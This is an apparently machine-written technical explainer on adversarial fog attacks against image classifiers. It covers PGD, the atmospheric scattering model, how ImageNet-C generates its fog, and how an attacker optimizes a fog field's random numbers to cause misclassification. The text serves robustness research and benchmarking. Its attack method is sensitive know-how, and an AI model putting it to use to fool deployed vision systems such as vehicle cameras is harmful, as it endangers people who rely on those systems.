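# Adversarial fog and haze: attacks that optimize noise fields and atmospheric-scattering parameters

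## What does fog do to an image, and what makes fog adversarial?

Optimized fog, known in much of the literature as "adversarial" fog, is artificial fog or haze generated from numbers that an attacker has chosen to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers build optimized fog mainly to test classifiers. Cameras on vehicles have to work in fog, and a classifier that works in average fog may still fail in a particular fog that no test included.

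Two foggy versions of the same dog photograph can contain the same amount of fog and differ only in its arrangement. In benchmark fog, such as that in ImageNet-C, a standard collection of artificially damaged photographs, the thick and thin patches are placed at random. In adversarial fog, an attacker with access to the classifier's inner workings chooses where they go. A person sees a dog in fog in both versions. The classifier will probably still label the first "dog", but it may give the second a different label with great confidence.

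Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, printed random and optimized versions of fog and three other distortions side by side. The random versions barely disturbed the classifier, while the optimized ones produced confident errors, though these example pictures don't measure how large the effect is in general. In a later rewrite with the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded the set of attacks to nineteen. They rated the harm from unoptimized distortions somewhat higher, as moderate, and reported large drops in accuracy after optimization.

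### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

The classifier assigns each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The loss is a number that measures how wrong this output is. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. For a picture of a dog, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many pictures, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

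To do that efficiently, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value alone rose slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a single-step attack that shifts every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

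Their explanation of why tiny shifts are enough is mostly arithmetic. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε*mn*. A shift of ε may be too small to see, but *n* is 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so the change in the sum can be large.

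Random shifts of the same size do far less, because their effects on the sum mostly cancel. Training on them also gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed handwritten digits, and these still misread 86 to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training. Fog differs somewhat from random shifts because it does not average out to zero. It brightens a picture and flattens its contrast wherever it falls. The cancelling argument applies only to the pattern within the fog, which is the part an attacker rearranges.

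In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for using a repeated version of the attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), as the standard test.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
2. Move the picture a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result lies outside the set of permitted pictures, move it back to the nearest permitted one. This is the projection.

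Then the attacker repeats the three steps; Kang and colleagues use 200 rounds when they evaluate a model. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which is a good reason to think PGD comes close to the worst case. But this evidence comes from small pictures and small pixel changes, and it may not apply to a search through kinds of fog.

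A white-box attack uses the classifier's own gradients. An attacker without access to them can optimize a picture against another network and hope that it also fools the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same attacked picture often fools networks with different architectures or training data. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks, though. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under attacks without gradient access. Kaufmann and colleagues give their attackers full white-box access because they want the attacks to be as strong as possible.

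### Limits on pixels

The third step of PGD needs a set of permitted pictures. Most researchers define that set by limiting a norm, which measures the size of a change, and call the result a norm-bounded attack. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an L2 limit the attacker may change a few values a lot or many values a little. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a short web summary of work by Kang and colleagues, includes an L-infinity example in which no red, green or blue value changes by more than 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A person still recognizes the picture, but a standard network misclassifies it with high confidence.

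Fog exceeds limits like these, and it is easy to calculate by how much from the formula used to generate most artificial haze.

### The atmospheric scattering model

*H* = *I t* + *A* (1 − *t*)

*I* is the brightness of a pixel in the clear picture and *H* is its brightness in the hazy one. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The airlight *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the lens, and it enters the pixel in the proportion 1 − *t*. In uniform air, transmission falls off exponentially with the distance *d* to the object:

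*t* = exp(−β*d*)

The scattering coefficient β sets how quickly it falls, so a larger β means thicker fog.

Consider a dark pixel of brightness 0.2, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Let *A* = 0.9, β = 0.1 and *d* = 10. Then *t* = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, and

*H* ≈ 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.64.

The dark pixel has turned light grey. A neighbour at the same distance with brightness 0.6 ends up at about 0.79, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.40 to 0.15. Haze multiplies the contrast between two equally distant points by *t*. The effect grows with distance. The same dark pixel would come out at 0.27 at depth 1 and at 0.87 at depth 30, where almost nothing but airlight is left.

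*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) uses the formula to add fog to clear street photographs and shows how to convert β to visibility. Visibility is the distance at which transmission drops to 0.05, which is 2.996/β. Fog by definition means visibility under one kilometre, so β is at least 0.003 per metre. *SynFog* (2024), a synthetic dataset for driving research, uses β values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. If depth is in metres, β = 0.1 means a visibility of 30 metres, in fog five times as dense as the densest in that dataset. *AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts its attack from the values 0.9 and 0.1, but it estimates depth from the photograph alone, so its unit of depth may not be the metre.

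This simple form of the formula assumes that *A* is the same across the whole image, which generally holds only by day, and that the air is uniform. Sakaridis and colleagues call the second assumption strong, though they find the results good enough to stand in for real fog. An attacker benefits from dropping both assumptions, because letting *A* and β vary across the image gives the attacker many thousands of numbers to adjust instead of two.

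### A visible change that leaves the label readable

The pixel in the worked example moved by 0.44, or about 113 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, where the L-infinity example allowed 32. If every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph moved that far, the L2 size of the change would be roughly 44,000. Kang and colleagues evaluate their ImageNet models at six L2 limits, the largest of which is 4,800. A limit loose enough to allow fog would also allow every other change of the same size, including painting a different animal over the dog, and then a "wrong" answer from the classifier might be reasonable.

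Fog is acceptable as an attack if a human would judge that the image's true label hasn't changed, a condition Kang and colleagues include in their definition. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) calls a similar idea task-perceptual similarity. Two images have it if people would give the same answer to the task for both, even when the images plainly look different.

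Their own task was steering a car, where the model outputs an angle rather than a class. They trained a CycleGAN, a generative network that learns to translate one type of image into another without matched pairs, to turn sunny road scenes into foggy ones. They added a term to the usual training objective that pushed a steering model's predicted angle at least 0.5 radians away from its prediction for the sunny scene. One steering model's predictions under this fog and under fog from an ordinary CycleGAN differed by about 1.1 radians on average, or some 60 degrees. This is the difference between the two foggy predictions, so it doesn't measure how far either was from the correct angle. Ten people judged the realism of the misleading fog, and on average a little under half found it realistic enough.

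### The attacker's problem

Write *F*(*x*, θ) for the picture that results from adding fog with parameters θ to the clear picture *x*. Let *f* be the classifier, *y* the true label and *L* the loss. The attacker then has to

maximize *L*( *f*(*F*(*x*, θ)), *y* ) over θ, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ ε,

where θ₀ is some ordinary starting fog and ε is the most by which the parameters may depart from it. Kaufmann and colleagues set up all their attacks in essentially this way. (Their printed formula asks for the minimum of the loss, which must be a slip, since a low loss on the true label means a correct answer.) A norm has come back into the problem, but it now measures the change in the fog's parameters. The pixels may move as far as the fog takes them.

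PGD works as before, except that it updates and projects the fog parameters. The chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. In the worked pixel, raising *A* by 0.01 brightens the result by about 0.006, and raising β by 0.01 brightens it by about 0.025. The attacker multiplies each pixel's response by that pixel's entry in the loss gradient, then sums over the image to get the slope for *A* or β. This requires a fog generator that is differentiable from end to end, and Kaufmann and colleagues had to rebuild several standard distortions, including fog, to make them differentiable. Where one parameter controls many pixels, the attacker can't freely brighten one pixel and darken the next, so fog attacks make large but rather coarse changes.

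The limit ε matters because a high enough β takes *t* to zero and makes every pixel equal the airlight, so neither a classifier nor a person can recognize the picture. Setting the limit below that point requires judgement. Kang and colleagues raise the strength of an attack until the accuracy of a network trained against it falls below 25%, or until the pictures start to confuse people. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that pictures remain recognizable under the eight attacks in their main score, but those attacks do not include fog.

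Kang and colleagues also use targeted attacks. They pick a wrong class at random and minimize the classifier's loss for that class. Causing one particular mistake is harder than causing any mistake, so a classifier can look more robust under a targeted attack than under an untargeted one of the same strength.

The contents of θ depend on how the attacker makes fog. θ may hold the coefficients of a noise field, a smooth random pattern that sets how bright the fog is at each pixel. Kang and colleagues optimize the numbers inside one procedure for generating such a pattern, and *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) applies a related method to aerial images, with no norm limit on the pixels. A noise field alone doesn't account for depth, so the fog can be thick over the dog's nose and thin over the wall behind it. θ may instead hold the transmission and airlight of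 the scattering formula, as in the attack by Gao and colleagues. Distant objects then tend to fade first, as they do outdoors, but the attacker makes the fog depart from this pattern in parts of the image.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian use a generative network, whose fog has neither sort of parameter. The attacker optimizes the network's weights during training, and the trained network then adds fog to any new image in a single pass. The attacker therefore has no density or airlight to limit or fine-tune for a particular image. For this reason, Gao and colleagues decided against generative haze, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe such attacks as often hard to bound.

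## How is the fog in standard benchmarks made?

The standard artificial fog for image classifiers is the fog in ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this collection, which consists of damaged copies of the validation photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich used 15 kinds of damage, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Fog is one of the weather effects, along with snow, frost and changes in brightness. Each kind has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the foggy pictures also have a little compression damage.

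A network's fog score is the sum of its error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The division makes scores comparable across corruptions, since fog tends to hide an object's class more than a change in brightness does. Training on the 15 corruptions is discouraged because the benchmark should measure how a network copes with corruptions it hasn't seen.

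The score is an average by design, because Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy on corruptions as they occur in nature. Each photograph gets its own fog pattern.

### Building the noise field

The paper describes the fog in one sentence, which names the diamond-square algorithm. The details are in the code, where one function generates a noise field and another blends it into the photograph. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes a copy adapted to several image sizes. According to a comment in that copy, the noise function is modified code from a map generator. Computer-graphics researchers devised the diamond-square algorithm in the early 1980s to draw artificial landscapes. The number it produces at each grid point, which sets the height of the ground in a landscape, is used as brightness in the fog.

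The noise function works from coarse to fine:

1. Take a square grid whose side is a power of two (256 by default) and set its top-left point to 0.
2. Find the centre of each square of known points. Give it the average of the square's four corners plus a random number.
3. Find the midpoint of each edge. It now has four known neighbours, two corners and two centres, which form a diamond around it. Give it their average plus a random number.
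4. Halve the spacing, shrink the range of the random numbers, and go back to step 2 until every point has a value.
5. Subtract the smallest value from the whole grid and divide by the largest, so that the field runs from 0 to 1.

The grid wraps around, so the neighbour to the right of the last column is the first column, and the bottom row connects to the top in the same way. A single starting point is therefore enough, because on the first pass it serves as all four corners of the only square.

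This example uses a 4 by 4 grid with rows and columns numbered from 0. The starting point, (0, 0), has the value 0, the first random number is 16, and all the others are 0. The only square has the starting point at every corner because the grid wraps, so the average is 0 and the centre, (2, 2), gets 0 + 16 = 16. The midpoint of the top edge, (0, 2), has the starting point to its left and right and the centre above and below it, again because of wrapping. Its value is (0 + 0 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 8, and (2, 0) gets 8 in the same way.

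On the second pass the spacing is 2. The point (1, 1) lies between corners with the values 0, 8, 8 and 16, so it gets 8. On a grid this small the other three centres share those corners and get 8 too. That leaves eight midpoints. The point (0, 1) has 0 and 8 at its sides and 8 above and below, which makes 6. The point (2, 1) has 8 and 16 at its sides and 8 above and below, which makes 10. The finished grid is:

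```
 0    6    8    6
 6    8   10    8
 8   10   16   10
 6    8   10    8
```

One coarse random number has moved 15 of the 16 pixels. If the random number at (2, 1), one of the last that the algorithm adds, is 4 instead of 0, that pixel rises from 10 to 14 and no other pixel changes, because no later average uses it. Eight of the grid's 15 random numbers affect only their own pixel in this way. Each of the four at the second-pass centres moves its own pixel by the full amount and four neighbours by a quarter of it.

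The proportions are much the same at full size. A 256 by 256 field has 65,535 random numbers, and 32,768 of them each affect only one pixel. The effects of the random numbers add together until step 5. The rescaling in that step complicates this slightly, because a number that creates a new highest or lowest value shifts every pixel's value. In the small grid, the rescaling only divides by 16, so the 6s become 0.375 and the 16 becomes 1.

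### How fast the randomness shrinks

The texture of the fog depends on how quickly the range of the random numbers shrinks from one pass to the next. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Plasma Fractal Notes*, a teaching page about noise fields of this type, compares several rules. Using the same range at every scale produces an image overwhelmed by noise. Adding randomness only at large scales produces a smooth undulation. Making the range proportional to the spacing, so that it halves on each pass, produces a natural-looking image.

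The ImageNet-C code stores an amplitude *w*, which starts at 100, and divides it by a setting called the decay after each pass. It adds *w* times a random draw between −*w* and *w* to each average. The range of the random numbers is therefore ±*w*², or ±10,000 on the first pass, and it shrinks by the square of the decay. It shrinks by a factor of 4 per pass at severity 1, where the decay is 2, but by a factor of only 1.96 at severity 5, where the decay is 1.4. The squaring may well be an accident, since the comments in the code describe the sum as the mean plus a "wibble" and don't mention any squaring.

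The accident does not harm the benchmark, because step 5 removes the overall scale. But anyone reproducing the fog who assumes that a decay of 2 halves the noise on each pass will get much rougher fog than ImageNet-C has at severity 1.

A 256 by 256 field takes eight passes. At severity 1 the random numbers on the last pass are 16,384 times smaller than those on the first, but at severity 5 they are only about 111 times smaller, so severe fog is rougher as well as thicker. At severity 5 the random numbers shrink by a factor of 1.96 per pass, which is close to the halving that looks natural, and the milder severities are smoother than halving would make them. The thousands of random numbers that each control a single pixel are barely visible in benchmark fog. They typically change a pixel by about one step on the 0 to 255 scale at severity 5, and by much less than one step at severity 1.

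### Blending the field into the photograph

The second function is short. It rescales the photograph to run from 0 to 1 and finds its largest value, *m*. It multiplies the noise field *p* by a strength *c* and adds the result to the photograph. The red, green and blue values of a pixel all receive the same amount, so the fog is grey. Then it scales everything back down:

*x*′ = (*x* + *c p*) · *m* / (*m* + *c*)

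The final factor ensures that no pixel is brighter than *m*. The function also clips values to the range from 0 to 1, but the scaled values are already within that range.

Each severity has two settings, strength and decay, which determine the last two columns below. The share of contrast assumes *m* = 1, which is about right for any photograph with a white or nearly white spot.

| Severity | Strength *c* | Decay | Contrast kept, 1/(1 + *c*) | Noise shrinks per pass by |
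|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 40% | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29% | 2.89 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 25% | 1.96 |

Even the mildest fog removes more than half of the photograph's contrast. The loss grows slowly at higher severities, which differ mostly in texture. Severities 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in roughness, so a network that does worse at 4 than at 3 is reacting to the fog's texture.

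Photographs without a bright spot lose more contrast. If the largest pixel value is 0.5, the photograph keeps 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 25% of its contrast at severity 1, as much as a photograph with a bright spot keeps at severity 5.

The fog is weaker for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10. Its strength runs from 0.2 to 1.5, so the pictures keep between 83% and 40% of their contrast. The thickest fog in that edition removes as much contrast as the thinnest fog in ImageNet-C, so "severity 5" is a different strength in each edition. Results on small pictures also may not carry over to large ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the paper, that robustness on 32 by 32 pictures did not predict robustness on larger ones. *MNIST-C* (2019), a benchmark of small,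 damaged pictures of handwritten digits, nevertheless includes a modified version of the same fog.

### The scattering formula without depth

The blend looks like an ad hoc trick, but it is a special case of the atmospheric scattering model, *H* = *I t* + *A*(1 − *t*). Set *m* = 1 and split the blend into two terms:

*x*′ = *x* · 1/(1 + *c*) + *p* · *c*/(1 + *c*)

Write *t* for 1/(1 + *c*). Then *c*/(1 + *c*) is 1 − *t*, and

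*x*′ = *x t* + *p* (1 − *t*).

This is the scattering formula with the noise field as the airlight. The transmission is constant across the picture and the airlight varies from pixel to pixel, but neither depends on depth. (For other values of *m*, the transmission is *m*/(*m* + *c*) and the airlight is *m p*.)

The noise field sets how much grey the fog adds at each point, not how dense the fog is. Bright and dark patches of the field let through the same share of the photograph, so the fog doesn't hide any part of the dog more than another. At severity 5, the photograph still spans about a quarter of the 256 brightness steps everywhere in the frame, and the noise pattern has three times the photograph's weight. The picture is presumably hard to classify because it has lost contrast and has this large pattern on top.

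The airlight also takes values that daylight fog would not have. Subtracting *x* from both sides gives *x*′ − *x* = (1 − *t*)(*p* − *x*), so a pixel gets darker wherever the noise field is darker than the photograph. At severity 1, a pixel of brightness 0.2 rises to 0.62 under a patch with *p* = 0.9 and falls to 0.14 under one with *p* = 0.1. A white pixel would darken at almost any position in the noise field. The dark patches look more like smoke or shadow than fog. The grey colour is more realistic, because fog scatters all visible wavelengths about equally, as *SynFog* notes.

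A constant transmission is equivalent to placing the whole scene at a single distance. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a transmission of 0.40 corresponds to a distance of 46 metres and a transmission of 0.25 to 69 metres. Severities 1 and 5 apply these respective values to everything in the frame, even a beetle right in front of the lens. For transmission to fall to 0.25 over one metre, visibility would have to be about two metres.

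### Fog that thickens with distance

Driving researchers reverse this, using one airlight for the whole picture and a transmission that falls with distance. Sakaridis and colleagues added this kind of fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken with pairs of cameras. Their Foggy Cityscapes covers 20,550 scenes at five values of the scattering coefficient, from 0.005 to 0.06 per metre, which correspond to visibilities from 600 down to 50 metres. In the densest version, a car 10 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast and a car 40 metres away keeps 9%, whereas in ImageNet-C both would keep the same share.

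Most of the work is in estimating how far away each pixel is. Comparing the two views of a camera pair gives depths, but they are noisy and many are missing. Sakaridis and colleagues divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of roughly uniform colour and fit a flat surface to the depths in every patch that has enough good ones. A patch without enough takes its surface from a nearby patch of similar colour. They convert the repaired depths into a transmission for every pixel, then smooth the transmission while preserving the photograph's edges, so that the fog behind a lamp post doesn't spread onto the post. They estimate the airlight once per picture from the photograph, ideally from a pixel of sky.

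They tested whether this care helps by training a network on the synthetic fog to label every pixel of a street scene, then running it on 101 real foggy photographs. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. A network that had seen only clear weather scored 34.9%. Further training on 498 pictures made with the full fog method raised this to 37.8%. Leaving out the smoothing gave 36.8%, and also filling the holes crudely gave 36.2%. All three gains depended on a learning rate that fell during training. With a constant rate, every version scored below 34.9%, though in the same order. More accurate distances seem to make more useful fog, but the differences are small, and labelling pixels is a different task from classifying whole pictures.

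The simulated fog still has errors. Sakaridis and colleagues found that sunny photographs make poor foggy images because their sharp shadows remain, so they kept only overcast scenes in their high-quality subset of 550 pictures. Edges between near and far objects were also a weakness. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding* (2019) describes an improved version that preserves these edges better by using human-drawn outlines of objects. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, whose depths are exact.

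The same paper describes a subtler error, which is to treat the depth stored in a driving dataset as the distance light travels through the fog. The stored depth is usually the distance from the image plane, and the light's path is longer than that towards the sides of the picture. For a point 30 degrees off the camera's axis, the path is about 15% longer. With a scattering coefficient of 0.02 and a stored depth of 100 metres, the transmission at that point is 0.10 rather than 0.14. Sakaridis and colleagues had already corrected for this in their own method.

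Depth-based fog is still in use. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds it to pictures from KITTI, another driving dataset, at visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 metres. It calculates the scattering coefficient from the fog droplets instead of picking a value. Mie theory, which describes how small spheres scatter and absorb light, gives the effect of a droplet of each size, and multiplying this effect by the concentration of droplets gives the coefficient.

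ImageNet's photographs come without depths, so none of this applies to them directly. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) got the depths from MiDaS, a network that estimates them from a single photograph. They criticize benchmarks like ImageNet-C for changing pictures uniformly, regardless of the scene's layout. For fog, this is true of the transmission but not of the airlight. Their fog, "fog 3D", uses the same formula as Foggy Cityscapes. They applied it and their other corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs to make a benchmark called ImageNet-3DCC.

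To make the two benchmarks comparable, they matched the strength of the corruptions. Where a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they tuned each of its five levels until the corrupted images were, on average, as similar to the originals as those in ImageNet-C are. They measured similarity with SSIM, a standard index of how well an image's structure survives. Fog has an obvious counterpart, so they presumably matched it too. If so, a network that does well on one fog and badly on the other would be reacting more to the form of the fog than to its amount.

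The realism of fog 3D is less certain, because neither of the two checks by Kar and colleagues compared it with real fog. In one, they applied three of their corruptions to indoor scenes using both estimated and true depth, and a network's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.79. In the other, they compared their images with the output of commercial effects software, but only for out-of-focus blur.

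Once the depths are known, the photograph, scattering coefficient and airlight completely determine depth-based fog. ImageNet-C's fog is less realistic, but it uses tens of thousands of random numbers per picture, which an attacker can optimize.

### Simulating the light and the camera

The scattering formula is a simplification, and *SynFog* describes what it omits. Light that bounces off the road and the buildings also illuminates the fog. At night, street lamps and headlights each create their own glow, which a single airlight can't reproduce. The formula also leaves out what the camera does to the light that reaches its sensor. In real photographs, noise becomes more prominent as fog thickens, because the fog weakens the light from the scene before the sensor adds noise. Adding artificial fog to a finished photograph makes the noise less prominent, because it dims the existing noise along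 with everything else.

SynFog therefore simulates the whole process. It builds 500 virtual driving scenes and traces the paths of light through fog, including the light that droplets scatter into the view from elsewhere. It then passes the result through a model of a phone camera, with its lens, sensor noise and colour processing. Each scene comes in two kinds of lighting (sky only, or sky plus lamps and headlights) and three densities of fog, which makes 3,000 foggy pictures.

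They tested the method in a glass chamber 1.5 metres long. An atomizer filled it with mist, a laser measured the density, and a phone photographed a chart of 24 colour patches as the mist cleared. The simulated pictures followed the changes in the real colours as the density rose, while pictures made with the scattering formula did not. They had darkened the chamber and lit it with lamps to imitate night, when the formula should be least accurate, so the test doesn't show that the formula fails in daylight.

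A second comparison used the same scenes and exact depths but changed the fog. The team trained one defogging network on SynFog and another on formula-based fog, then ran an object detector on real foggy photographs after each network had defogged them. On one set of photographs, the detector's average precision was 69.7% with the SynFog-trained network and 59.7% with the formula-trained one. On another set, it was 55.3% with both.

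The ten-point gap is hard to interpret. The same network reached 67.9% on the first set when trained on Foggy Cityscapes, which uses the same formula with worse depths. Foggy Cityscapes provided many more training pictures, and they were photographs of real streets, so the formula alone probably doesn't explain the low score. The evidence for simulating sensor noise is more consistent but modest. With a different defogging network, adding the noise raised the detector's precision by 2.0 points on the first set and 0.8 on the second.

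Simulating fog realistically by tracing light through it takes so long that SynFog offers only 1,350 training image pairs, compared with 8,925 in Foggy Cityscapes. The ImageNet-C code, by contrast, needs only a few averages and additions per pixel.

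## How does an attacker tune the random numbers inside a fog field?

The ImageNet-C code draws tens of thousands of random numbers to make one foggy picture, then discards them. The Fog attack by Kang and colleagues keeps the numbers and adjusts them until the classifier misclassifies the picture. The diamond-square algorithm still turns the numbers into a noise field, so the result looks like ordinary artificial fog with its bright and dark patches in different places.

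For one photograph, the attack runs like this:

1. Draw the random numbers as usual, but store them.
2. Build the noise field from the stored numbers and blend it into the photograph.
3. Run the classifier on the foggy picture and compute its loss for one wrong class, which the attacker picked at random at the start.
4. Compute how fast that loss would change with each stored number.
5. Move every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If a number leaves its permitted range, move it back to the nearest end.

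Kang and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times per picture when training a network against fog, and 200 times when evaluating one.

Step 4 needs a differentiable version of the algorithm, which is possible because the algorithm only averages, adds and rescales. Kornia, an open-source library of image operations, includes a version that its documentation describes as differentiable. The user can supply the function that produces the random numbers, so an attacker could pass in one that returns stored numbers instead of fresh ones.

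### From pixels back to random numbers

The slope for a random number comes from the same kind of sum over pixels as the slope for airlight or density.

In the 4 by 4 grid worked through earlier, the first random number is the one at (2, 2). Raising it by 1 raises the pixels by these amounts, before any rescaling or blending:

```
0      0.375  0.5    0.375
0.375  0.5    0.625  0.5
0.5    0.625  1      0.625
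0.375  0.5    0.625  0.5
```

Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 1 with the brightness of each pixel in the two left columns and falls at a rate of 1 with the brightness of each pixel in the two right columns. The left columns contribute 3.25 to the sum and the right columns −4.75, so the slope is −1.5. The attacker raises the number because this brightens the right half more than the left, which lowers the loss.

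Now suppose the rates alternate between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard. The sum is then zero, and the attacker gains nothing by raising or lowering this number. The number at (2, 1), however, changes only its own pixel, so its slope is that pixel's rate. An attack that sets every pixel separately can fully exploit a chessboard pattern, but a fog attack can exploit it only through the numbers that the algorithm adds last.

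### Nearly one number per pixel

On its first pass the algorithm adds three numbers, one at the centre of the only square and two at edge midpoints. Each later pass has four times as many squares as the one before. A field of 256 by 256 pixels takes eight passes and so has

3 × (1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁷) = 65,535

random numbers, one fewer than its pixels. The only pixel without a number of its own is the starting point in the top-left corner, which stays at 0 until the rescaling. The documentation of YAMLE requires the side of the field to be a power of two, so 256 is the smallest size that covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Some of the numbers affect only the part of the field outside the photograph.

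If the size of the random numbers is not limited, an attacker can choose them to make the fog field form any pattern with a 0 in its top-left corner. Each pixel of the field is the average of four neighbours plus its own number, so the attacker can work backwards from the pattern. Subtracting from each pixel the average of the neighbours that the algorithm would use there gives the numbers that produce the pattern. Uniform fog gives the attacker less control because it has only a density and a brightness.

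The restriction therefore comes from the size of the numbers, whose permitted range shrinks with each pass. Before the final rescaling, every pixel must lie within the permitted range of its neighbours' average. The short description of Fog by Kang and colleagues does not give the rate of shrinking, so the table below uses the two extreme settings of ImageNet-C as a guide. It shows each range as a share of the range on the first pass.

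| Pass | New numbers | Grid spacing afterwards | Range, mildest fog | Range, severest fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 128 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 12 | 64 | 25% | 51% |
| 3 | 48 | 32 | 6.3% | 26% |
| 4 | 192 | 16 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 768 | 8 | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 3,072 | 4 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 12,288 | 2 | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 49,152 | 1 | 0.006% | 0.9% |

At the mildest setting, the visible part of the pattern depends almost entirely on the first 63 numbers, so the attacker can control little beyond where a few broad banks of fog lie. The most severe setting also allows patches about 16 pixels across to stand out from their surroundings. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph fits a grid of roughly 14 by 14 such patches, which is enough to brighten a dog's muzzle and darken its eyes.

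Neither setting allows sharp outlines, so the teapot could appear only as a blur. For brightness to change abruptly between two neighbouring pixels, some of the last numbers would have to equal half the difference in brightness. If that difference were as large as the first-pass range, those numbers would be more than fifty times the limit, even at the most severe setting.

### Faint detail may still matter

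The last pass uses three quarters of the random numbers. In ImageNet-C's most severe fog, these numbers change the brightness by about one step, which nobody would notice, but an ordinary classifier may react strongly to the change.

Kang and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, at six L-infinity limits, the smallest of which lets each colour value change by one step. The network gets 86.7% of clean pictures right. Its accuracies under the six attacks add up to only about 26.5 percentage points, so it gets at most 27% right at the one-step limit.

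That pixel attack can set red, green and blue separately, but grey fog has one number for all three, so faint detail in fog should do less damage. However, the fog has already removed much of the photograph's contrast.

Optimized fog may thus fool a classifier in two ways at once, by placing broad patches where they mislead it and by adding a faint pixel pattern like those in ordinary adversarial examples. The results of Kang and colleagues do not separate the two effects. If the faint pattern caused most of the errors, the attack would have little to do with fog. A simple test would be to hold the numbers of the last three or four passes at their random starting values and optimize only the rest.

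If the attack keeps the rescaling at the end of the benchmark's algorithm, fine detail could become stronger, because the rescaling stretches even a nearly flat field to the full range. If an attacker moved all the coarse numbers close to zero, the rescaling would amplify the fine ones. But the coarse numbers start at random values, and the search may not move them that far.

### How far the numbers move

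Kang and colleagues set the step size for fog to √(0.001/*n*), where *n* is the number of steps. This gives a step size of 0.01 for the 10 steps used in training and about 0.0022 for the 200 steps used in evaluation.

If a number moves by the full step in the same direction every time, it travels *n* × √(0.001/*n*) = √(0.001*n*) in total, which is 0.1 in training and 0.45 in evaluation. If its slope keeps changing sign at random, it typically ends up only about 0.03 from where it started, however many steps the attacker takes. Longer runs therefore let numbers with a consistent slope move farther.

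Random numbers of this kind usually run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and 0.45 is less than half of either range, so the optimized fog would be an altered version of the random fog it started from. A different random start would produce a different result, and some starts may produce much worse fog than others.

The accuracies Kang and colleagues report are therefore upper limits, since a better search could only lower them. They repeated their evaluations with 50 steps instead of 200 and found only minor differences. For fog, 50 steps allow half the movement, so this is reasonable evidence that running the same search for longer would add little, but weaker evidence about other kinds of search. But they also cite a network that seemed to resist an L2 attack until other researchers ran the attack for a million steps.

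Kaufmann and colleagues found the same problem with DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled pictures. Ordinary PGD with an L-infinity limit of 4 reduced the larger version's accuracy to 15.3%, while a version of PGD that tunes its own step size reduced it to 0.8%. Fog may behave differently, but this example is a good reason not to treat modest accuracy under plain PGD as strong evidence of robustness.

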